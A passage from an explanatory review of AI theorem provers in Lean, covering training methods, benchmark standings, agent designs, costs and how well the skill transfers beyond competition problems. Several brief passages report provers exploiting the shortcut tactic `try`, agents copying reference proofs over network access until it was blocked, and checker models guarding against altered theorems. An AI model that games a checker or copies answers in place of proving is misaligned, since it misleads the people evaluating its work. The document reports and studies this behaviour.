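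Lin and colleagues suspected that the Goedel models had learned shortcuts, such as the tactic `try`, which runs another tactic and carries on whether or not it works. The average number of uses per proof rose from 1.5 to 5.2 after GRPO and to 10.9 after DPO. Penalizing long proofs reduced this to 1.1 in the DPO model, but the score with 3,200 attempts then fell to 63.1%. Frequent use of `try` was therefore probably not what limited the gains. A loss of variety is a more likely cause. The Goedel team later saw the same problem in its second prover and countered it by averaging models.

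The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. In the made-up example above, the student proved 149 of the 1,000 hard problems with 16 attempts each, and the teacher only 16. With 3,200 attempts each, the teacher would have proved about 959 and the student practically all of them. If an ability means being able to prove a problem given that many attempts, the student has gained almost no new ones, yet it is ten times as likely to prove a hard problem in any one attempt. For someone who can make only a few attempts, this improvement matters more than the range of problems a model could eventually prove.

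The range of problems a model can solve can also grow indirectly. Practice on easier problems may raise its chance of solving a problem it has never solved from practically zero to high enough that a few thousand attempts can produce a proof. This depends on having problems of intermediate difficulty, which is why STP trains a conjecturer and the Goedel team writes variants. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies when a loop between a conjecturer and a prover can enlarge the set of theorems the prover can prove. Most earlier self-play theory concerned opponents in a game, whereas a conjecturer and a prover cooperate in different roles.

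How much a prover learns also depends on how much of Lean's feedback the training uses. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained STP further on 10,000 examples. With only a pass-or-fail reward, its miniF2F score with 32 attempts barely changed, from 55.9% to 55.7%. They then added a reward for each tactic. Every tactic in an accepted proof gets 1. In a failed proof, every tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The method then subtracts the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded from each reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, a tactic in an accepted proof earns 0.75, a tactic before an error −0.30, and a faulty one −0.35.

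Trained with both kinds of reward, STP reached 57.1% with 32 attempts and 59.2% with 64, gains of 1.2 and 2.5 points over the original model. Kim and Yun did not test thousands of attempts, so their results cannot show whether the model gained new abilities. But they show that a prover can learn more from Lean than a small gain from pass-or-fail training would suggest. Kimina-Prover Preview discarded Lean's error messages during training, so it may not have learned all it could from Lean.

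## How do small provers compare with frontier models now?

Goedel-Prover-V2 had the best score on PutnamBench when it came out in 2025, solving 86 problems. PutnamBench now has 672 problems, and by September 2026 at least four systems had solved all of them. General-purpose models power three of the four, and the fourth is a closed commercial system.

### The standings

The table combines the leaderboard totals of 9 September 2026 from *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026), the January totals for older provers from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026), and the score from *Leanstral 1.5* (Mistral AI, 2026).

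| System | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | Undisclosed | 672 |
| Lwin's agent | Claude Opus 5 | 672 |
| Humanfia's agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 |
| NEAR AI's agent | DeepSeek V4 (open) | 672 |
| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) in its June paper | 642 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Its own, 119B (open) | 587 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Undisclosed | 581 |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro with a specialised prover | 462 |
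| Minimal agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 365 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Its own, 32B (open) | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Its own, 671B (open) | 47 |
| Kimina-Prover | Its own, 7B (open) | 10 |

Differences of a few problems on PutnamBench mean little, partly because the benchmark has changed. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the system found 28 Lean statements that did not match the original problems, and that PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all the corrections. Earlier provers were tested on the faulty versions. The totals also come from the easier setting, in which the statement includes the answer.

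Most Putnam problems have published solutions, so some of the models' apparent skill could be memory. An agent with access to files or the internet can also look for a proof. Lwin caught agents doing this in earlier runs, where their proofs were nearly identical to the reference proofs, and then blocked all network traffic except to the model's provider. Results on new problems suggest that copying is not the main reason provers succeed. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the December 2025 competition and the other four within days.

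Several systems have perfect scores on PutnamBench, so it can no longer rank the strongest. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses harder problems, mostly known theorems that can be stated with mathlib's existing definitions but are not expected to be easy to prove in Lean. The organizer hoped that public frontier models would be unable to solve most of them at launch. Anyone can submit solutions, and a program checks that each one proves the original statement. The organizer usually dropped a problem if Aristotle, a well-known and publicly available prover, could solve it with a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage.

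On 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led lean-eval with 45 solved problems. By 23 November, Axiom Prover led with 264, although the organizer had added problems in the meantime. Those 264 include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension 3. The small provers trained on competition problems, which are far from this kind of mathematics.

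### Bare models and agents

The table of standings mixes bare models and agents. A bare model writes a proof of a given statement without running Lean. An agent can run Lean, read the errors, search mathlib for useful theorems and try again. The three families of small provers are essentially bare models, except that Goedel-Prover-V2 has two rounds of correction.

In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested one general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both ways. This open model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The table compares its results with those of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B without self-correction. The PutnamBench scores for DeepSeek-V4-Flash come from a random sample of 200 problems.

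| System | Attempts | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, bare | 32 | 88.1% | about 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bare | 32 | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Lean and search | 32 | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Goedel-Architect | 1 run | 99.2% | 76.0% |

Without tools, the small prover does as well on the hard benchmark as a general model with nine times as many parameters, and beats it by 20 points on the easier one. So specialised training still helps a model write Lean without feedback. But when the general model can run Lean and search the library, it solves eight times as many Putnam problems.

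Requena and colleagues, at the Barcelona company Axiomatic AI, studied which parts of an agent matter by building one with as few parts as possible and adding more one at a time. They tested it on 100 Putnam problems. A model proposes a proof and Lean tries to compile it. If compilation fails, the model receives the errors and revises the proof, up to 50 times. If the proof compiles, a second model checks that the first has not altered the theorem or cheated in some other way.

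Each of the frontier models tested (two Claude 4.5 models and two Gemini 3 models) solved only about 5% of the problems when given 20 separate attempts and no feedback. Revising in response to errors improved results the most, followed by a memory of earlier attempts, without which the agent repeated its mistakes. The best memory was a short set of notes that the model rewrote after each attempt. Searching mathlib and the web helped less.

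With Claude Opus 4.5, the finished agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench, although nobody had fine-tuned the model for proving. (The leaderboard lists 365 solved problems, which is 54.3%.) The loop helped strong models more than weak ones, a difference that did not show in their scores without it. In the loop, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. A third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, and more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's, came from importing library files that did not exist or that belonged to older versions of Lean, compared with 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's errors.

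A loop alone was not enough in 2025. On the January leaderboard that Requena and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28 problems with ten tool calls per problem, a third of Goedel-Prover-V2's total. By about December, ordinary coding agents could do much better. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reports that its best set-up found 213 proofs with little more than written instructions and a checker. The later agents had both better models and larger budgets, so these scores don't show how much each contributed. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's April 2025 score of 38% on miniF2F is out of date as a guide to what general models can do. They had become good enough at Lean to use its error messages to fix their own proofs.

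The Numina team replaced its own prover with Numina-Lean-Agent, which runs on general models and solved all twelve problems of Putnam 2025. In the forum thread about that result, one participant asked whether the team had chosen the agent's settings in advance or adjusted them after seeing attempts fail. If the team adjusted them, the proofs would be closer to a collaboration between people and AI.

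### Hilbert: a general model plans and a prover fills the gaps

Small provers could still be useful as parts of a larger system. The best-known example is Hilbert, from September 2025. It first tries to prove the theorem directly. If that fails, a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasons about the problem in words and writes a Lean sketch with gaps, using theorems that a search tool finds in mathlib. After Lean has checked the sketch, Hilbert extracts each gap as a separate theorem and gives it to a specialised prover. If the prover can't fill a gap, Hilbert splits that gap again. Finally, it assembles the pieces into one proof.

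On PutnamBench, Hilbert solved 462 problems, more than five times the 86 that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved alone. Most of that gain came from Hilbert's planner, Gemini. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a collection of published results, includes a version of Hilbert with the same structure but with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the planner. It solved only 88 problems, so Hilbert's structure apparently adds almost nothing on problems this hard when the planner is weak.

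The specialised prover's contribution is harder to isolate. Chung and colleagues reimplemented Hilbert with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles, removing the specialised prover. This version solved 83.6% of the miniF2F test problems in one run, compared with 99.2% for the original. When they let the model run Lean while filling the gaps, the score rose only to 84.4%. The original may have done better because of its prover, but it also had a different planner and a much larger budget. Chung and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

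Goedel-Architect uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash for every step and has no specialised prover, although several of its developers had worked on Goedel-Prover-V2. The model first writes a blueprint, which lists definitions and lemmas and records which lemmas each proof may use. Copies of the model then try to prove all the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a search tool. For each lemma, the model returns a proof, a proof that the lemma is false, or an explanation of what went wrong. It then revises the whole blueprint, keeping the lemmas it has already proved. Hilbert, by contrast, keeps splitting whichever piece has failed, so it may spend a long time on a plan that cannot work.

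A problem from the 1971 Putnam shows why disproofs help. The task is to show that if n^c is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a non-negative integer. According to one lemma in the blueprint, if a function f from the natural numbers to the integers never decreases and always satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b), then f(n) = n^k for some k. The model found a counterexample, the function that is always 0, and the next blueprint excluded it by adding the condition f(1) = 1. Chung and colleagues report such disproofs on 292 of the 672 problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 was also trained on negated statements, but here a disproof improves the plan while the system works on the problem.

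The system proved 200 problems with only the first blueprint and 508 after 16 rounds of revision. When it started from informal proofs and had up to four runs per problem, it proved 597. DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, wrote those informal proofs, so this result needed no closed model.

### Leanstral 1.5

The strongest recent evidence for specialised open provers is Leanstral 1.5, which Mistral AI released in early July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. It solved every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 Putnam problems. It also set records on two collections of graduate algebra problems.

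Its developers started from Mistral AI's first Leanstral, released in March, which belongs to the company's Mistral Small 4 family of general models. They then trained it in three stages: mid-training (which continues a model's general training on more specialised text), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In one part of the reinforcement learning, the model had to prove or disprove a theorem, and could revise its attempt each time Lean reported errors. In the other, it worked in a folder of Lean files, editing them, running commands and checking in Lean which goals remained. Leanstral learned to rely on tool calls, which the Goedel team had avoided.

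The effect is clearest when the budget changes. These are the Putnam problems that Leanstral solved with eight attempts each:

| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

With the shortest limit, Leanstral does about as well as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B did with 32 attempts of up to 30,000 tokens. With longer limits, it does better. Four million tokens are far more than it can read at once, so it periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues.

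Among larger specialised systems, LongCat-Flash-Prover solved 41.5% of PutnamBench with 118 attempts per problem, according to Chung and colleagues' comparison. LongCat's developers released the model but not the full system around it. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 or 581 of the problems, using up to ten days on an NVIDIA H20 processor for each, but ByteDance released neither the model nor the system. Leanstral solved slightly more, and anyone can download its model.

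Mistral AI also tested Leanstral on changes that people had made to a Lean project about Fermat's Last Theorem. Leanstral succeeded on 43.2% of them with eight attempts and cost a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 39.6%. Anthropic had released a newer Opus model by then, so the result does not show that Leanstral is ahead of the frontier.

In another test, the company used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 projects written in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translated the code into Lean. Leanstral then guessed what the programmer had intended, wrote properties that the code should satisfy, and made four attempts to prove each one. If all four failed, it made four attempts to prove the opposite. It proved that the code violated 47 of the properties. Eleven of these violations pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub.

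One of the bugs was in a function that decodes "zigzag" encoding, which stores negative numbers as positive ones. An odd number u stands for −(u + 1)/2, so 1 means −1 and 3 means −2. The largest number that fits in 64 bits, 2^64 − 1, is odd, and adding 1 to it gives a number too large for 64 bits. The program then either crashes or silently produces a wrong answer, but ordinary tests rarely include that value.

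The automatic search found five new bugs, which is a useful result, but 36 of the 47 violations did not point to real bugs. Writing the specifications was less reliable than proving things about them. If the Lean translation of the code was right, the proofs of those 36 violations were correct, and the properties were probably not what the programmer had intended.

### Is Leanstral a small prover?

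Leanstral has 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6.5 billion for each token. The model contains 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and activates four at a time, according to Mistral AI's download page, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*.

Leanstral has fewer active parameters than Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, and active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token needs. But Leanstral needs much more memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and so the computer must hold all the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Leanstral takes up about 238 gigabytes and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B about 16. Mistral AI's recommended set-up spreads Leanstral over four processors, whereas the 8B prover fits on one.

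The total parameter count is also a better guide than the active count to how much knowledge a model can store, since different experts can store different things. By that measure Leanstral is a large model that takes little compute to run, and its success doesn't show that a prover with 8 or 32 billion parameters could do the same.

Leanstral is evidence of what a specialised model can do, but it does not show that a prover can reach this level without frontier models. Mistral AI names the training stages but does not disclose who or what wrote the fine-tuning examples. They could have come from people, the company's own models, other open provers or a frontier model.

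Mistral AI lists Leanstral as deprecated from 29 September 2026, less than three months after its release, though the weights remain free to use.

### What does a proof cost?

The number of attempts is a poor basis for comparing agents because researchers count attempts differently. Rute explained on the Lean forum in January 2026 that some count only independent runs, even if an agent calls models thousands of times in each one, while others multiply the number of runs by the number of calls per run. Hilbert and Aleph Prover work in similar ways and are both expensive, but the leaderboard lists very different numbers of attempts for them.

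Tokens are better, as long as the calculation allows for the size of the model. As a rough rule, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token, solved 86 Putnam problems with 184 attempts at each and up to 40,000 tokens per attempt. Its maximum for one problem was therefore

184 × 40,000 × 32 billion × 2 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 operations

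Leanstral had eight attempts of up to four million tokens:

8 × 4 million × 6.5 billion × 2 ≈ 4.2 × 10^17 operations

Leanstral solved almost seven times as many problems as the small prover under nearly the same compute limit. The rule for estimating compute leaves out attention over long contexts, which adds more to Leanstral's total. Even so, a lower compute limit doesn't explain the small prover's low score. Goedel-Architect did even better for the compute it used, solving half of its 200 sample problems with about seven million tokens per problem. With 13 billion active parameters, that is about 1.8 × 10^17 operations per problem.

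Requena and colleagues put Hilbert's full budget at 1,880 million tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for their minimal agent. They estimate that Hilbert needed about a hundred times as many tokens as their agent to reach the same score.

The cost per problem depends on which spending is counted. Chung and colleagues spent $294 on a run that solved 508 of the 672 problems. They report $0.21 per solved problem, which counts only spending on the problems the system solved. Dividing the $294 by all 672 gives $0.44 per problem. But someone who wants proofs must also pay for the failed attempts, so the fairest figure is $294 / 508, or $0.58 per solved problem. On the same basis, the minimal agent's $12.60 per problem becomes about $23, if its average over several benchmarks also holds for PutnamBench.

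| System | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 672 | $73.98 |
| Humanfia's agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 |
| Minimal agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 365 | about $23 |
| Lwin's agent, Claude Opus 5 | 672 | $4.72 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | about $4 to $4.60 |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs | 597 | $1.65 |
| Goedel-Architect | 508 | $0.58 |
| NEAR AI's agent, DeepSeek V4 | 672 | $0.17 |

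(Leanstral's range allows for both readings of the company's "about $4 per problem". The $0.17 is a reported mean, and may not include every retry.)

Hilbert is missing because its developers did not publish its full cost. Chung and colleagues estimate that a single run over the benchmark costs about $163,000, or $244 per problem attempted.

A system's average cost also looks lower if it stops before the hardest problems. In January, Aleph Prover had solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 each, at an average cost of $23. Raising the limit to $400 brought the total to 637 and the average to $54. If those are averages per solved problem, the additional 137 proofs cost about $167 each. Mistral AI compares Leanstral's $4 with averages of $54 to $68 for Aleph Prover, but those Aleph Prover runs solved at least 50 more problems than Leanstral. The $23 run is closer in difficulty, and Leanstral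 still costs less than a fifth as much.

A frontier model can now write a proof of a Putnam problem for a few dollars. Some of the largest differences in the table come from the prices companies charge for their models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different agents, both solved every problem, but one cost nine times as much as the other. Lwin's agent usually needed few corrections, with a median of seven compilations and 27 minutes per problem.

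The cheapest perfect score was achieved with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged to be about eight months behind the frontier in April. Weaker open models can therefore already replace frontier ones on competition mathematics, but these are large general models running in a loop with Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and related small provers still have the practical advantage of running on a single graphics processor, without sending anything to an outside company.

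## Does the skill carry over beyond competition problems?

A prover that runs locally is useful only if it can prove the theorems its user needs. The three families trained mostly on problems from school competitions and exercises. Ren and colleagues describe DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training data as mostly high-school mathematics, chiefly number theory and algebra. Mathlib already defines the numbers, functions and inequalities in such problems, and it supplies many of the lemmas needed to prove them.

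A safety proof usually begins with new definitions. Here is a toy example, a tank that must never hold more than 10 units of water:

```lean
structure Tank where
  level : Nat
  inletOpen : Bool

def step (t : Tank) : Tank :=
  if t.level < 8 then ⟨t.level + 1, true⟩ else ⟨t.level - 1, false⟩

theorem step_safe (t : Tank) (h : t.level ≤ 10) :
    (step t).level ≤ 10 := by sorry
```

The controller adds a unit of water when the level is below 8 and otherwise drains one. The proof needs only two short cases, but mathlib has no lemmas about `Tank` or `step`, so a prover has to work from the definitions. A real system could have hundreds of definitions across many files, and lemmas that exist only in that project.

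A prover could fail on such a theorem because it doesn't know enough mathematics, because it can't work with unfamiliar definitions, or because it writes for an old version of Lean. More training on mathematics would help with the first problem but not the other two. Published tests partly distinguish these causes.

### Undergraduate mathematics and combinatorics

The best evidence that the skill carries over comes from ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as analysis, topology and abstract algebra. With 1,024 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's 671B prover solved 37.1% of the 186 test problems and its 7B prover solved 29.6%. STP, the self-play prover, had earlier solved 26.9% with 25,600 attempts. Both DeepSeek scores are less than half of what the same models achieved on miniF2F with as many attempts. Still, the larger model's 69 university-level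 proofs are a lot for a model trained mainly on school problems.

Transfer from school mathematics may not explain all of this success. The 671B prover's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had probably already learned a good deal of university mathematics. The fine-tuning data also included variants of problems from ProofNet's validation half.

*Fyan* (2026) tests a newer agent on ProofNet but does not use published results as a baseline, because those results come from a different Lean translation of the benchmark and far more attempts.

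A switch to combinatorics was enough to lower the provers' scores, even on competition problems. CombiBench has 100 competition problems in combinatorics, a subject that miniF2F mostly leaves out. With 16 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's 671B prover solved 12, its 7B prover solved 10 and Kimina-Prover Preview solved 7. Ren and colleagues could run only 77 of the problems, so the 671B prover's success rate on those was nearly 16%.

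### Graduate algebra

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested all three families on algebra at three levels. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems from honours and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. Each model had 64 attempts per problem, and Goedel-Prover-V2 ran without self-correction. The last row gives February 2026 results for the minimal agent from Requena and colleagues, which works in a loop with Lean.

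| System | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 62.7% | 3% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 48.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 36.0% | 2% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 51.3% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal agent (2026) | 98.0% | 66.0% | 24.0% |

On the textbook exercises, DeepSeek's prover beat every general model in the 2025 test, but at the next level of difficulty it no longer led o3. The minimal agent scored much better without a larger token budget. It used at most 2.8 million tokens on a FATE-H problem, while the provers could use about 4.1 million (64 attempts of up to 64,000 tokens each).

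FATE-H is hard for people too. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours to solve five problems in ordinary language, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they received and 21% of those from FATE-X. Running even a cheap agent on FATE-H is still expensive. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) reports running Claude Code with Sonnet 5 on the 100 FATE-H problems with a limit of $1 per problem. Each run cost between $90 and $98, so the agent must have spent close to the limit on most problems.

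The provers write an informal proof before their Lean code, so Jiang and colleagues had mathematicians grade the informal proofs separately. On FATE-H, Goedel-Prover-V2's first informal proof was correct for 48 of the 100 problems, DeepSeek's for 39 and Kimina's for 35. Yet with 64 attempts at each problem, each model proved only two or three of the 100 in Lean. For a third to a half of the problems, the prover could do the mathematics but not write it in Lean. On FATE-X, no prover got more than nine informal proofs right, so the mathematics itself was too hard.

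One FATE-X problem is to show that a group with 396 elements can't be simple, meaning it must have a normal subgroup other than itself and the trivial one. In one case of its argument, DeepSeek's prover assumed 99 subgroups of four elements each, counted three non-identity elements for every subgroup, and concluded that the group would have too many elements. This count is valid only if no two of the subgroups share a non-identity element. Showing that is a difficult and essential part of the proof, and the prover skipped it.

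Missing knowledge in the underlying model may not be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model built from the same base as the 671B prover, wrote correct informal proofs for 71 of the FATE-H problems. DeepSeek-V3, also built from that base, wrote 40, about as many as the prover. Jiang and colleagues noticed that R1 could sometimes find and repair a flaw in its argument, while the prover tended to start again or just reword the argument. Training in Lean had apparently not made the prover better at informal mathematics. However, R1 proved none of the FATE-H problems in Lean.

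Experts also examined the Lean code in the 39 attempts where DeepSeek's prover got the mathematics right. They found misunderstandings of Lean's rules or syntax in 36 attempts, and missing or misused mathlib definitions and theorems in 35. The code departed from the informal argument in only three. One was a proof that the sine of 1° is algebraic, meaning it is a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. The informal proof correctly used roots of unity. The Lean code instead used a lemma that would apply only if the real numbers were a finite extension of the rationals, which would make every real number algebraic.

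### Easy inequalities in new combinations

Provers can also fail when the mathematics is easy and every definition is familiar. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, collected 75 inequalities that follow from standard techniques and made two simple variants of each. Suppose the original is x² + y² ≥ 2xy for positive x and y. One kind of variant repeats the inequality with new letters and multiplies the two copies:

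(x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw

The other kind makes a substitution. For example, replacing each variable with its square root gives x + y ≥ 2√x√y. Anyone who can prove the original should find both variants easy.

These are the scores for the two 7B provers, averaged over the benchmark's three equal groups of problems:

| Prover | Attempts | Original | Two copies | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
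| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 32 | 66.2% | 47.0% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 3,200 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 62.7% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 7B | 32 | 50.2% | 18.9% | 36.2% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 7B | 3,200 | 66.7% | 42.7% | 48.0% |

A person would prove the two copies separately and multiply the results. Most of the provers Zhao and colleagues tested relied heavily on giving `nlinarith` a few facts about squares, an approach that gets harder as the number of variables grows. The provers' informal reasoning often described the right strategy, but their Lean code didn't follow it.

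DeepSeek's prover held up best, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because it was trained on subgoals. If so, what it learned from V3's plans is useful beyond the problems it trained on.

The weakness was hard to remove by training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the first Goedel-Prover on about 8,000 proofs of variants made from 25 of the original inequalities. With many attempts allowed per problem, its score on the two-copy versions of those 25 rose from 4% to 56%, but it barely improved on variants of the other 50.

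General models of the time also had trouble. Even with 16 attempts and a Lean proof of the original inequality in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved only 36% of the two-copy problems in one group.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the later Goedel-Prover-V2. Its performance fell only slightly on the rewritten miniF2F problems, which suggests that it may be less brittle than the provers of early 2025, but most of those problems were not made by combining two others.

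### Unfamiliar names and definitions

The Natural Number Game is a Lean tutorial in which players build up arithmetic from a few axioms, without mathlib. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, disguised it by altering names such as `add` and `succ`, with six levels ranging from the original names to completely random strings. Each model tried each of the 68 theorems five times at every level. The prompt contained the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics.

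The disguise had no statistically significant effect on DeepSeek-Prover-V2's accuracy (p = 0.31). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also did not get significantly worse, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did. All five models took longer. Li left out Goedel-Prover-V2 for lack of computing power.

This result counts against the idea that DeepSeek's prover merely matches familiar words to familiar proofs. It doesn't rule out a small loss of accuracy. The disguised theory is also still ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognize even if its output doesn't show it, and the definitions are short enough to all fit in the prompt.

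Small provers have solved few theorems from research projects. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) tested models on 613 major theorems from six Lean projects, including projects on Fermat's Last Theorem and the prime number theorem. Each model had 128 attempts per theorem and could see the preceding part of the file. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved an average of 8.8% of the theorems per project, and the 7B Kimina-Prover Preview solved 3.2%. In total, DeepSeek's prover solved 47 of the 613 theorems and Kimina's solved 15. Llemma, an older mathematical model with no special training in proof search, solved 26.

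The DeepSeek score is probably too low, because Poiroux and colleagues limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, which may have left no room for reasoning. When the model reasons first, its attempts on miniF2F average more than four times that length.

Minor lemmas helped DeepSeek's prover more than informal proofs did. In the main test, Poiroux and colleagues hid the projects' minor lemmas, so a model had to find such intermediate results itself, and the prover solved 47 theorems. It solved 80 when they left the lemmas in, and 55 when they kept the lemmas hidden but supplied a human-written informal proof. However, some of the informal proofs were too terse to be useful, and one consists only of the claim that the result is immediate from two other named results.

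The closest newer figure is the 43.2% that Leanstral 1.5 scored on changes to a Fermat's Last Theorem project, but the tasks were different and Leanstral could run Lean while it worked.

*Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) tested all three families on 2,206 theorems from five Lean repositories. Each model had one attempt to write both the statement and the proof from an English description. An answer counted as correct only if the later theorems that depended on it still compiled. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B got 31.0% right, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B 30.0% and Kimina's 8B student 23.4%. The best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 38.9%. The provers come much closer to general models here than in most other tests, but 1,564 of the theorems come from a single undergraduate textbook, and the task tests writing statements as well as proving them.

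The gap is wide in program verification. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, on topics such as compilers and programming languages. Given eight attempts per theorem and the relevant definitions and lemmas, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 5.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, which could also revise each attempt up to three times, proved 41.0%. The average theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 of its project's own definitions and lemmas, and models failed more often when these formed long chains. Xin and colleagues did not isolate the reason for Goedel-Prover-V2's low score. On an easier subset of 100 theorems, Gemini 3 Pro proved 65. By October 2026, Lwin found that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex could prove between 93 and 100 of them.

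These tests suggest that new names do little harm to a prover like DeepSeek's when a theory is small and the prompt contains all of it. The prover does worse when a proof depends on many project-specific results, especially if it has to find some of them itself.

### An old version of Lean

Lean and mathlib change quickly. Ren and colleagues ran all their tests on Lean 4.9.0, and the Goedel team also used Lean 4.9. By early 2026, Li was using Lean 4.27, and *Fyan*'s tests in September used 4.32.2.

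A new version of mathlib can break a correct proof. For example, mathlib has replaced `div_le_iff`, a lemma for moving a denominator to the other side of an inequality, with `div_le_iff₀`. A prover that has learned only the old name will keep using it, and its proofs will fail once mathlib drops that name. This may explain some of the mathlib errors that the experts counted in the FATE proofs, because that category includes wrong names for lemmas that exist.

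Staying on the old version has a drawback too. Ren and colleagues had to leave out nine of PutnamBench's 658 problems because they were incompatible with Lean 4.9.0. Some of the 23 problems they dropped from CombiBench were also incompatible.

But an outdated version of Lean can't explain most of the failures on research projects. Poiroux and colleagues ran each project in its own version, between 4.7 and 4.14, and Kim and colleagues used repositories on versions 4.3 to 4.10. These are fairly close to the version on which DeepSeek and the Goedel team tested their provers, yet the scores were still low. DeepSeek's prover also handled the disguised Natural Number Game on Lean 4.27, where it needed only basic tactics and the definitions in the prompt. The version probably matters most when a proof relies heavily on mathlib.

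It also matters less to an agent that can run Lean. Outdated library files also caused trouble for the Gemini models in Requena and colleagues' tests, but an agent sees the error and can look up the current name. The three families of provers get little or no such feedback.

An individual user can't easily separate the possible causes. In a Lean forum thread, *great 8b models for generating lean proofs?*, Cha (2026) described trying Goedel-Prover-V2-8B on a desktop computer. The model proved two lemmas about sequences, including one that a sequence is constant if each term equals the one before. It then failed on two theorems about sets and one about lists, all written for Lean 4.27.

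None of the three theorems needs advanced mathematics. One of the set theorems says that two sets are equal exactly when some function from the first onto the second leaves every element unchanged. The unusual wording of this simple fact may have been the obstacle, but so may the version of Lean. Cha proved the set theorems by hand and posted ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking's proof of the list theorem.

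## Does checking the proofs make their origin irrelevant?

Anyone can check ChatGPT's proof of Cha's list theorem by running it through Lean, without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. The same is true of much larger proofs. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days to generate and has 13 million lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Nobody will read all of it, but if the kernel accepts the proof and is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, then the theorem holds regardless of who wrote the proof or how the writer was trained.

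The rules the kernel enforces are about as safe as ordinary mathematics. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translated a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory plus some axioms about very large sets. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal proof to oversee AI, concludes that formalization leaves people one essential job, confirming that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

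This argument assumes that the proof reaches a sound kernel and that the statement means what its readers think it means. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had problems with both.

### A skill that turned out to be a bug

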